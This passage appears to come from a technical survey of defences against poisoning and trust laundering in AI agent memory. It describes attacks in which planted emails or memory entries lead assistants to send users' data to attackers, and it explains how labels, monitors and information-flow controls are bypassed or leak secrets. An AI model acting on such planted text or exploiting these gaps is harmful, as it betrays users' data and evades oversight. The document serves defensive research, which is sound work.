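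A single rejection freezes an entry's promotion and attaches a warning, although people can still confirm the entry for their own use. The next eligible users who need the entry then form a panel to decide the dispute. In the version Jiang and colleagues tested, the panel has up to 31 members, and 20 acceptances clear the entry while 12 rejections remove it. Because these thresholds add up to 32, one more than the maximum panel size, a full panel always reaches exactly one of them. A cleared entry still needs N endorsements before promotion.

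Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry gains promotion in a single attempt. Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer catches it. Suppose N is 10 and the attacker controls two identities, one of which may join panels. The entry can succeed in two ways:

- Nobody rejects it. At least eight honest users must then miss the problem, which has a probability of at most (1 − q)⁸.
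- Someone rejects it, but a panel clears it. At least 19 of 30 honest panel members must then accept it.

With q = 0.6, these chances are at most 0.07% and 0.83%, or about 0.9% in total. Raising N reduces only the first, so beyond a certain point better reviewers help more than additional ones. An attacker can also reword the entry and try again, and each version counts as a new attempt.

In five billion simulated attempts, promotion rates stayed below the limit, even when the attacker adapted to the rules. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing saved each user an average of 2.36 confirmations, a reduction of 38%.

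### Results on Trojan Hippo

Trojan Hippo, a benchmark by Das, Piet and colleagues (2026), tests attacks that lie dormant in an agent's memory. An attacker sends an email to someone who uses an AI email assistant, and the assistant stores the text in its memory. When the user raises a sensitive subject such as health or tax in a later session, the stored text leads the assistant to send the user's message to the attacker. These attacks succeeded up to 85–100% of the time against unprotected assistants using Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5-mini. They were no less successful after 100 harmless sessions.

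Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. The table gives the range across the four models. The usefulness score is a harmonic mean over seven groups of ordinary tasks, so it is 0 if an agent scores 0 on any group. The first two rows are for a common type of memory that retrieves stored passages by relevance.

| Protection | Usefulness (out of 100) | Successful attacks |
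|---|---|---|
| None | 54–99 | 0–80% |
| No outgoing email after an untrusted read | 0 | 0% |
| PerMIT, accepting every request | 86–96 | 0–10% |
| PerMIT, with the agent's own model as verifier | 79–90 | 0% |
| PerMIT, with a small separate model as verifier | 50–80 | 0% |

Even when PerMIT accepted every request, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so most failed without a verifier rejecting them. In some cases the quarantined model had already returned a harmless value or refused the attack. The zeros in the last two rows are therefore weak evidence that the verifiers can recognise an attack. The unprotected and baseline tests also used only 20 cases per combination, so 10% is two attacks.

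The verifiers also rejected 8–32% of requests during harmless tasks, which explains some of the lost usefulness. Jiang and colleagues did not test attackers who tailored their text to the verifier.

In another experiment, communities of up to 90 agents built a shared memory while handling simulated customer support for a telecoms company, without human involvement. The team submitted 12 entries containing attacks, and none became community-confirmed. The table shows how well new agents using the memories from the 90-agent communities did on unseen tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

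| Model | No shared memory | PerMIT | Shared memory without the promotion filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Shared experience helped two of the three models, but all three scored higher with unfiltered memory than with memory filtered by PerMIT. The filter's value therefore has to come from keeping attacks out, and 12 attacks are too few to measure precisely how well it does that. Jiang and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from shared memory in a banking version of the experiment, where agents could already look up most of what they needed.

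### Raising a party's level on its record

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) lets a party earn a higher trust level through good behaviour. The system gives a level to every user, agent and outside environment, with smaller numbers meaning more trust, and information starts with the level of its source. A trusted verifier can raise a party's trust level once a score based on its past conduct exceeds a threshold, such as 0.98. A violation lowers the trust level.

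The score uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a success rate from past results. In the simplest version, s clean operations and v violations give an estimate of (s + 1)/(s + v + 2). A party with no violations would pass 0.98 after 49 clean operations, and a party with one violation would pass it after 98. SAFEFLOW also weights operations by how sensitive the information was.

Under this rule, a good record raises the trust of everything the party sends later. A fraudster could submit 49 accurate invoices and put a false account number on the fiftieth. An honest supplier's level would also stay high for a time after someone broke into its systems. PerMIT avoids this because each endorsement covers one exact text, but every new text then needs new endorsements. A track record, like an attestation, is better evidence for a party's starting level than for a particular item.

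### Whether the vouchers are independent

Adding reviewers helps only if they do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose eight reviewers each miss 40% of poisoned entries. The chance that all eight miss a given entry is 0.07% if their errors are independent, but 40% if they all miss the same entries.

PerMIT's limit requires each honest reviewer to have at least a chance q of catching the entry, even after every earlier reviewer has missed it. This does not assume independence directly, but copies of one model are unlikely to satisfy it, because if seven copies have missed an entry, the eighth will probably miss it too. Pools based on organisations may not help, since two organisations can use the same model. In the 90-agent communities, one model family did all the work, including the reviews. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlated verdicts increase the risk of promoting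 poison, and they recommend drawing reviewers from diverse models and users.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models share errors when judging which of two answers is better. They made ten judges from five open-weight models, using two prompts for each. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges n correlated ones are worth:

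n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

The most accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly estimates that a panel of nine was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

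The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different developers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40).

Mixing strong and weak models made a larger difference in their tests. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight models raised that to 3.8. The added independence did not make the panel more accurate than a smaller one, since its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. These experiments tested judgements of answer quality, and models may share errors to a different degree when they look for poisoned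 entries.

People who vouch for the same data can also depend on a common source. Suppose two clerks separately confirm the supplier's new account number by calling the phone number on the invoice, and both reach the fraudster. Labels can show this dependence if each confirmation's level is the meet of the levels of everything the clerk relied on. The invoice's phone number has level 0, so both confirmations do too. If a clerk instead calls the number in the company's register, the invoice no longer determines who answers.

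## How trust is laundered through summaries, tools and memory

Re-certification raises a label through a reviewable decision, but trust can also rise without any decision. Suppose the accounts agent reads the fraudster's email and saves a note giving the supplier's "new" account number. A week later, the memory system treats the note as the agent's own knowledge, at level 2, and the payment goes through.

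### What counts as laundering

Trust laundering is a rise in the effective trust of data that no authorised endorsement produced. The effective trust of data is the level at which the system lets it influence actions, whatever its recorded label. Suppose x depends on sources with levels s₁ to sₙ, and nobody with authority has endorsed any of them. Writing ≰ for "is not at or below", x has been laundered if

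effective trust of x ≰ s₁ ⊓ … ⊓ sₙ

One of the note's sources is the email at level 0, so any effective level above 0 is laundering.

Prompt injection is a different problem from trust laundering. The note contains a false number but no instructions, so even a model that ignored every planted instruction could have written it. An injection can also change a model's plan without laundering any trust, if the context label correctly falls to 0.

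A user who vouches for the fraudster's number makes a mistaken endorsement. The user had the authority to decide, and a reviewer can later find the decision and reverse it. Laundering leaves no such decision. It also differs from forging a label, which requires an attacker who can edit the stored labels or sign with a stolen key. In laundering, every record can be genuine, because the agent did write the note and its signature is valid.

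*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also distinguishes laundering from provenance loss, in which a system loses the record of where data came from. If the system assigns level 0 to data of unknown origin, the loss makes the data less useful but does not launder it. The data is laundered if, after the loss, it appears to have more authority than its origin justifies.

### Three channels

Data can be laundered when an agent summarises it, when a trusted tool repeats it, or when several planted copies appear to agree. The table shows how each of these could happen to the fraudster's account number in a system where the agent and its internal tools have level 2.

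| Channel | Where the meet belongs | Correct level | Level assigned | Reason for the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own summary | when the agent saves the note | 2 ⊓ 0 = 0 | 2 | the system labels the note by who wrote it |
| A trusted tool's output | when the tool returns its result | 2 ⊓ 0 = 0 | 2 | the system labels the result by which tool sent it |
| Planted agreement | when the system combines the items | 0 ⊓ 0 ⊓ 0 = 0 | 2 | the system counts matching items as independent evidence |

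Agents often save short notes instead of full transcripts, and these notes can misstate where information came from. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's notes presented outside text as the user's own history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. In one set of tests, 99% of the notes from attack cases did so, but only 8.3% of the attacks led to a harmful action. An agent's memory can therefore contain many laundered notes even when few attacks succeed.

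Agents without a memory feature have the same problem, because when a session grows longer than the model can read, the system replaces older messages with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that designers can add a check where a memory manager chooses what to store, whereas this kind of summary has to cover the whole session. A context label would still protect the session if the enforcement layer kept the label unchanged when the summary replaced the messages.

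In the second channel, a company's document search tool might return a passage from the fraudster's invoice. The tool reports the passage accurately, but the fraudster wrote it. Xu and colleagues therefore apply a tool's trusted status only to the connection to the tool, and give the content the label of the least trusted input.

In the third channel, an attacker might plant the same account number in an email, on a web page and in an uploaded document. The meet of the three trust levels stays at 0, so the error comes from a separate rule that raises trust when sources agree. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it as evidence arrives. When the system judged reliability from wording, a confidently phrased falsehood scored 0.96 out of 1. When Singh instead used the lower of a source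 score and a wording score, flooding the memory with false entries never succeeded, compared with a 100% success rate against simpler memories.

Singh's rule takes the meet of two scores, but the probability update that follows is not idempotent, so repeated entries can still shift the result. Singh describes the protection as bounded. It also fails if a trusted tool relays false entries, unless the system tracks where the tool's data came from, which Singh's implementation does not do.

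### Tracing where a memory came from

Lineage tracking records which earlier items influenced each new memory. In *MemLineage*, each entry has a signature and a list of parents, the items that were in the model's context when it wrote the entry. Each link from a parent p to an entry c has a weight w between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. The entry's label is the meet of the labels of all parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

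label(c) = meet of label(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

*MemLineage* gives less safe data higher labels, so it applies the same rule by taking the maximum. It proves that if a chain of links above the threshold connects an untrusted item to an entry, the entry is also untrusted, however many sessions the chain spans.

Signatures alone do not achieve this. In one test, the agent summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. A system that checked only signatures trusted the summary because an authorised party had signed it. *MemLineage* kept the link to the document and blocked the resulting email.

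The guarantee depends on the weights. Giving every parent a weight of 1 accounts for everything in the context, but it also lowers the label of notes that did not use the untrusted text. Another option is to have a second model estimate each weight, but influence can then fade along a chain. In one simulated schedule, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the previous weight. The fifth link's weight is therefore 0.22, which a threshold of 0.3 would miss.

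If no parent exceeds the threshold, *MemLineage* labels the entry trusted. This is mathematically correct, because the meet of an empty set is the top of the lattice, but it is a dangerous default. An attacker who gets the second model to give every parent a low weight obtains a fully trusted entry. *MemLineage* acknowledges this risk and lets operators choose "untrusted" as the default, although that blocks more legitimate work.

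### Malleable defences

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives a general account of why such defences fail. Louck's labels have three levels: untrusted, agent and trusted. A defence D assigns one of these to each memory item x. The attacker can apply any sequence t of the three laundering channels. The defence is malleable if, for some x and t,

D(t(x)) > D(x)

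It is non-malleable if D(t(x)) ≤ D(x) for every x and t. The term comes from nonmalleable information flow, which Louck adapts to agent memory.

Louck checked three theorems in a small formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, using a model checker, a program that explored every state the model could reach. The security condition forbids any item of untrusted origin from causing a consequential action, such as a payment, unless two independent trusted parties support it or the user has just authorised that exact action.

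1. Any defence that decides by an item's content, or by a lineage link that rewriting can break, is malleable and violates the condition. The checker found a three-step example: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
2. If the system does not fix each item's origin at the moment of writing, some reachable state violates the condition.
3. A defence that decides by origin, and raises trust only through two independent trusted parties or a fresh authorisation, satisfies the condition in all 3,270 reachable states.

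Louck uses induction to extend the third result towards memories of any size. The model checker confirmed that no single step breaks the condition, but the argument that this holds for any number of slots and sessions was made by hand.

The theorems assume that paraphrasing changes an item's wording and links but never its origin, so within the model paraphrasing cannot defeat a defence that reads only the origin. A real system has to work out that the note about the supplier came from the email, which is the hardest part in practice. Louck also assumes that every origin label is correct when the system first stores an item.

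### TMA-NM and the two-voucher rule

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, has four parts:

- *Origin binding.* When the system stores an item, it records the channel the item came through. Items from the user or a trusted tool may support actions, the agent's own notes may inform its answers, and outside text may not support any action.
- *Propagation.* Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted.
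- *Elevation.* An untrusted value can support an action if at least two independent trusted parties confirm it, or if the user authorises the action.
- *A log.* The system records each decision in a form that reveals later tampering.

The first two parts take the greatest lower bound, and the third is endorsement by a quorum of vouchers. Two vouchers count as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to different organisations or administrative domains, and do not draw on the same source. For a supplier's account number, two independent vouchers might be the company's register and a confirmation from the bank. Three planted documents do not count as vouchers, because none is a trusted party.

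A user's authorisation covers one action with a specific tool, value and amount, and works only once. The authorisation becomes invalid if the payee changes after the user agrees.

The propagation rule depends on what the agent passes to a tool, so the company has to choose the approved tools carefully. A document search can receive a harmless query from the user and still return the fraudster's invoice. If that search were on the approved list, the rule would label the result trusted. Jiang and colleagues avoid this in PerMIT by treating all tool output as untrusted, which requires more confirmations.

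### The benchmark

Louck compared TMA-NM with four alternatives on simulated tasks in 12 areas, including finance and healthcare. The tests used eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In a direct attack, the planted item reaches memory unchanged. The laundering column shows the average across the three channels.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed legitimate actions run without asking |
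|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 192 attacks on each channel succeeded against TMA-NM, which puts the true attack success rate below about 2% with 95% confidence for tasks like these. TMA-NM did not achieve this by blocking everything, since it and every other defence allowed all the legitimate actions that two trusted parties had confirmed.

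The 47% for lineage tracking averages very different results across the three channels. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 74% of the time through summaries, 68% through tools and 61% through planted agreement. Lineage tracking stopped the attacks through planted agreement, because the links to the untrusted items survived, but gave little or no protection on the other two channels. In a follow-up with three models, Louck changed the method's default from "trusted" to "untrusted" when the links were inconclusive. Attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but 74% of those through tools still succeeded, and the stricter default blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

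In a separate set of tests, Louck also removed TMA-NM's parts one at a time. These tests used blatant attacks, disguised attacks and attacks by someone who knew the design.

| Version | Successful attacks (blatant / disguised / informed) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44% / 28% / 22% | 96% |
| Full TMA-NM | 0% / 0% / 0% | 96% |
| Without origin binding | 44% / 28% / 22% | 96% |
| Without elevation | 0% / 0% / 0% | 77% |
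| Without the log | 0% / 0% / 0% | 96% |

Origin binding therefore provides all the measured security, while elevation makes it possible to complete tasks that depend on outside information.

Requiring vouchers means the user has to confirm more actions. With a threshold of two, an action based on an untrusted value goes ahead automatically if two vouchers are available, and otherwise the user has to approve it. With a threshold of three, the user also has to approve actions that have only two vouchers. The amount due on an invoice usually appears nowhere else, so the accounts agent would have to ask about almost every bill. Louck did not measure how often two independent sources exist in real work.

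The two-voucher rule can also fail when an attacker controls two independent trusted parties. No attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one, but 67% succeeded with two. Requiring three vouchers brought this back to 0%. When the two compromised parties belonged to the same domain, a system that simply counted vouchers let through 67% of attacks, while TMA-NM counted the two as one and let through none.

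### What the comparison supports

Jiang and colleagues object that Louck's information-flow baseline treats everything the agent retrieves from memory as trusted. They argue that the baseline's failures apply to that configuration and do not prove that every use of CaMeL, FIDES or similar systems would fail.

The objection is sound, and the figures support it. The baseline did no better than an undefended agent, even against direct attacks, because it never received an untrusted label that it could act on. The result still confirms that labels have to outlast the session. If an information-flow system stored the email's label with the note, as SPA does with its saved results, it would refuse the payment for the same reason TMA-NM does.

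Lineage tracking calls for similar caution. Louck's version loses the link when the agent paraphrases a text. *MemLineage* obtained its main results with a stricter setting that gives every parent in the context full weight, so rewording a note does not remove the link. The 47% is therefore a good reason to be cautious about estimated links, but a poor estimate of how the stricter setting would perform.

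TMA-NM's score depends less on the models than the benchmark's size suggests. The models decide only whether to attempt a harmful action. A fixed rule then refuses it, using origin labels that the test system assigns correctly. Louck acknowledges that tracing which stored value an agent used is harder when nobody can see inside the agent. The tests with different attack styles traced values by matching text, which an attacker could evade. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that correct origin labels stop laundering, but it gives little reason to think a deployed system could always assign them correctly.

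TMA-NM also restricts actions but not answers. If the fraudster's number is in memory, the agent may still tell the user that the supplier has changed banks, though it has to show where the claim came from. PerMIT prevents this by hiding unconfirmed text from the main model until someone accepts it.

### Lost doubt in handoffs

Caveats can disappear in the same way as labels, even without an attacker. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) describes what happens when one component makes an uncertain choice and passes only the result to the next. Suppose an agent is choosing among three search queries, and gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% in one case and 36%, 34% and 30% in another. It sends only the first query both times, so the search tool receives nothing that distinguishes a firm choice from a near tie. The next component may then rely on the result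 more than it should, which the paper calls confidence laundering.

They measured how much of this doubt different kinds of handoff preserve. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times with the help of a web search. They counted a question as uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. A second component tried to identify the uncertain questions from what the model passed on. The ranking score below is the chance that the second component rates a random uncertain question as more uncertain than a random certain one, so guessing would give 0.5.

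| What the first component passed on | Ranking score | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a confidence score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a written description of its doubts | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The answer alone preserved little of the doubt, and adding a single number preserved less of it than adding a written explanation. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of task, and it measures the consistency of the model's answers, not their correctness. Passing on internal states also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually do not give, and a receiving component that can use those states.

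A confidence score cannot replace a trust label, because a model can assign high confidence to its summary of a fraudster's email. The score can safely lower a label or prompt a check, but it should never raise one.

Written warnings are just as easily lost. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that ordinary summarising and memory steps often drop the label "unverified" from a claim, and that many models acting as safety monitors then approve risky actions more often.

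### Why labels belong outside the text

A label written into a note is part of the text that a model rewrites. The model may omit it, and an attacker can write a false one. Checking the note later does not help. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* explains that once an earlier step has discarded a source, it cannot be recovered from the remaining wording.

Xu and colleagues tested several places to keep each note's source and trust level. Their own system stores them in separate fields that the summarising model cannot change. Before a risky action, an ordinary program called the gate reads those fields and applies the meet to the sources behind the action. The table shows results for two models on 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions that the user had confirmed.

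| Method | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen2.5-3B | Attacks that succeeded, Llama3-8B | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, no defence | 87% | 100% | not reported |
| Searching ordinary summaries for signs of their source | 87% | 100% | not reported |
| Summaries that state their sources, no gate | 97% | 100% | not reported |
| Summaries that state their sources, with a filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
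| A gate without reliable source labels | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A gate with separately stored labels | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Searching the summaries came too late, and stating the sources without enforcing any rule did nothing to stop the attacks. The filter in the fourth row worked as well as separate labels, so text can carry the information if the summarising model preserves it every time, even when an attacker has written part of what it is summarising.

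Asking a model to infer the source afterwards was not an adequate substitute. On a set of tasks with many irrelevant memories, a strict version of this check blocked every legitimate action, while a permissive version let through 98.4% of attacks.

Separate labels can also survive software that rewrites memories. Louck connected TMA-NM to Mem0, a widely used memory system that has a language model extract and reword facts before storing them. TMA-NM kept the facts' origins in its own record, so the rewording did not affect that record. No attacks succeeded with TMA-NM, while 50% succeeded without it, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went ahead in both cases.

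The enforcement layer has to label data when storing it, while it can still see the sources. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a memory system that assigns each label at that point and lets a program give its own data a lower level than the program's, but never a higher one.

Keeping labels separate gives attackers a reason to target them directly. Xu and colleagues' system gives a missing source the lowest trust level, so when they deleted 20% of the source records, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%. When they instead forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

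## Influence that labels miss

Untrusted data can influence an action even if every stored label is genuine and the system computes every meet correctly. This happens when the influence travels through something the system does not record as a source, such as a step that a program skipped or a request that the system refused.

### Branches that do not run

Fenton's program leaked a secret through an assignment that never ran. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's label tracking can leak secrets in the same way. In their example, an agent manages a customer's bank account, and an attacker wants to know whether the balance exceeds some threshold. CaMeL blocks a plan that emails the attacker from inside a branch that depends on the balance. But a plan can first store the answer in a variable, and CaMeL raises that variable's secrecy label only if the assignment runs. If it doesn't run, the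 variable's unchanged value still reveals the answer, but the variable stays public, so a later step can act on it.

The same gap can leave a value with too high a trust label. Suppose a plan sets "approved" to true, then changes it to false if the supplier's email mentions a dispute. If the system lowers labels only for assignments that run, "approved" stays at level 3 when the email mentions no dispute, even though the email's author determined the outcome.

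A language model's decisions are harder to trace because they involve no visible branch. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web and then runs code on the results. A planted search result leads it to send the results to an outside address instead. The planted text changes which tool the agent calls, so comparing that text with the data in the call may not reveal its influence.

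Their auditing system, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's log. To test for this kind of influence, it replaces the suspect text with neutral text and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. On 400 scenarios that the team wrote, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed flows and false alarms, compared with 0.522 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. That baseline looks for known paths between tools, so the comparison is weak evidence about context labels. A context label would fall as soon as the model read the planted result, and would cover whatever the model did next. NeuroTaint can help show which text influenced the agent, but only after the agent has acted.

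### Labels that stop at the edge of an agent

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows how a label can disappear between agents that each follow CaMeL's rules. One agent coordinates the work, a second reads a database of job applicants, and a third sends messages. The user asks the agents to send a summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

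The first two agents treat the database text as untrusted, and their plans do not change. The coordinator then includes its summary in a request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as an instruction from its user. The messaging agent's planner reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its plan. The level 0 text therefore gains the authority of a user's instruction without endorsement.

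The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the data's labels attached. The receiving planner sees only the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The standard attacks therefore rarely exploited this gap, although the database example shows it exists.

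### What a refusal reveals

A log of forbidden operations can leak a secret. As remedies, Denning mentioned blocking such operations without recording them, or recording them only once they pass some limit. Both make programs harder to debug. The lack of error messages is a bigger problem for an agent, because the model uses those messages to correct its plan.

When a plan fails, CaMeL asks the model for another one, using an ordinary Python loop outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. Each new plan therefore starts with a clean label, even though errors from the previous attempt helped shape it. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this influence, but the fact that a policy blocked an attempt is still one bit of information. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run. Garby and colleagues object that an untracked loop can repeat the leak until it reveals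 the whole secret.

Chinaei studies what an agent can learn from a single refusal. Suppose planted text tells an agent to read a protected password file, and the system answers "permission denied" instead of "file not found". This reveals that the file exists, and the agent can email that fact to an outsider. Because the agent received no protected data, a system that labels only returned data would not flag the email. Chinaei calls this *causality laundering*, although it mainly leaks secrets rather than raising trust.

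Chinaei's defence, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of tool calls, the data they returned and the calls it refused. It gives each call the lowest trust level of any recorded data that the call depends on, directly or through earlier calls:

trust of a call = meet of the levels of its recorded data ancestors

A call with no recorded ancestors gets the highest level, so the formula alone would treat the email about the password file as fully trusted. To prevent this, ARM also links each refusal to the agent's next call and blocks any call whose history contains such a link.

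This link is a guess based on timing, since nobody can see whether the refusal affected the model, so ARM will block some harmless calls. A literal implementation of the published algorithm would also record the second refusal and use it to block the third call, and so on for the rest of the session. If only the original refusal created a link, an agent could wait a little and then pass on what it had learned. Chinaei acknowledges that ARM can miss delayed leaks.

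The evaluation used three hand-built scenarios:

- the email about the password file
- an untrusted email that a formatting tool rewrites before the agent sends it on
- a contact record with a trusted name and an untrusted address

ARM blocked all three attacks in under a millisecond each. A simple baseline, which accepts any value that appeared earlier in the session, blocked none. Chinaei designed each scenario around a feature that the baseline lacks, so the results show that ARM's features work as intended. The tests included no live model and no standard benchmark, so they did not measure how often ARM would interrupt ordinary work.

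### Labelling the conversation as well as the data

Garby and colleagues' language, LLMbda, closes the gap in Fenton's program by labelling every value. The result of an "if" carries the condition's label whichever branch runs. Programs cannot overwrite a computed value, so a skipped assignment cannot hide any influence.

The conversation with the model changes as a program runs, so it has its own label, which works like a context label. Suppose a program sends the model the message "x is false" and then sends "x is true" only if some untrusted value is true. If the program skips the second message, the conversation's label does not fall, but the model's later answers still depend on the untrusted value. LLMbda prevents this by stopping any program that tries to add a message to a conversation from inside a branch less trusted than the conversation.

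The retry loop also has to run inside LLMbda, where an error caused by untrusted data would lower the trust of the next plan. The team's agent therefore tests its plans on made-up data first. Reading a file returns a fixed placeholder, and sending money has no effect. These errors contain no outside data, so the agent can use them to write a better final plan that is still trusted. However, it cannot repair the final plan if real data causes a new error.

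### Noninterference when answers are random

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two runs may differ even if no untrusted data influenced them. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. For two starting points that differ only in their untrusted data, μ₀(r) and μ₁(r) are the chances that each produces the trusted result r. For either starting point, the chances of all possible results may add up to less than 1, because the program may never finish.

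The theorem states that there is a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every result r

μ₀(r) ≤ ω(r) and μ₁(r) ≤ ω(r)

The table shows how three versions of an email might affect a trusted decision about a payment.

| Email | Pay | Do not pay | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The theorem permits the difference between A and B, since ω can assign 60% to "pay" and 40% to "do not pay". It rules out the difference between A and C, because ω would have to assign at least 70% to "pay" and 40% to "do not pay", a total of at least 110%. If the program always finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. If it might not finish, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the differences) is at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 5% for A and B.

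The proof constructs ω from a modified version of the language, which skips any computation that comes to depend on untrusted data and returns a dummy value instead. A program run in this version therefore behaves identically for both emails. It also gives every trusted result at least as high a probability as the original program does, so its probabilities can serve as ω.

The theorem covers every endorsement-free program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run. Lean, a proof assistant, checked the theorem's proof and a second proof that the interpreter, which runs the agent and calls the model, follows the language's definition. The second proof rules out the kind of mismatch found in CaMeL, where label tracking fails in particular features of the code.

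### What the theorem excludes

The theorem allows untrusted data to determine whether a program finishes. An attacker's email may therefore prevent a payment by making the program stop, even if it cannot change the recipient.

For secrets, this exception can leak more than the one bit people often cite. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues show in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that the one-bit limit holds only if a program produces no output until it ends. A program that publishes numbers as it counts upwards, then loops forever when it reaches the secret, reveals the entire secret. A crash can have the same effect.

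They also prove that an attacker can do no better than such a search, which takes up to 2ⁿ steps for a secret of n bits. A four-digit PIN is easy to find this way because it has only 10,000 possible values, but searching for a 128-bit key is infeasible. An untracked retry loop removes that protection, because at one bit per attempt, 128 attempts could reveal the key.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL also does not block leaks through timing, error behaviour or the number of times a loop runs. If a secret determines how many requests an agent makes, anyone who can read the server's log can learn about the secret by counting them. The paper suggests capping loop repetitions, combining the requests into one, or asking the user before any action that changes something. LLMbda's theorem describes the results of a program and its conversation, so it does not cover running time either.

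The theorem also treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, and connecting them to real ones remains future work. The proof about the interpreter assumes that each of the model's answers depends only on the conversation it receives. A commercial service that remembered earlier sessions would break this assumption. The theorem does not limit how an endorsed value affects trusted results.

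### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues also compared their agent with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table shows how many of 48 runs succeeded when there was no attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, checks always on | 36 | 31 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 | 18 |

The LLMbda agent did about as well as CaMeL with checks turned off, given the wide margins of error on 16 tasks. Its policies are looser than CaMeL's, so better tracking does not explain all of its lead over CaMeL with checks. For example, its payment tool requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted amount. The agent can also endorse values, which accounts for some of the tasks it completed.

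With three models, the LLMbda agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. But in two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attack needed a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. Planning before reading untrusted data is usually enough to stop those attacks. The 423 runs from the remaining pairings are a better test of the labels.

CaMeL without policy checks also resisted attack in all but five of its 622 completed runs, so these attacks cannot show how much protection the labels add. Two of the five failures came from a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. Before seeing the file, the model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents still determined which tools the agent used.

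Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent involved a request to pay according to a file that the attacker had replaced. The plan endorsed the file's contents, and blocking endorsement stops the attack. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks out of scope for information-flow control because resisting them would require judging whether the text looks suspicious. CaMeL's developers also excluded such attacks from what their system is meant to prevent.

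### Errors in the first labels

Even complete tracking depends on someone labelling the sources correctly. Chinaei notes that ARM protects separate fields only if developers give those fields suitable levels. Otherwise, an untrusted email address in a trusted contact record inherits the record's level.

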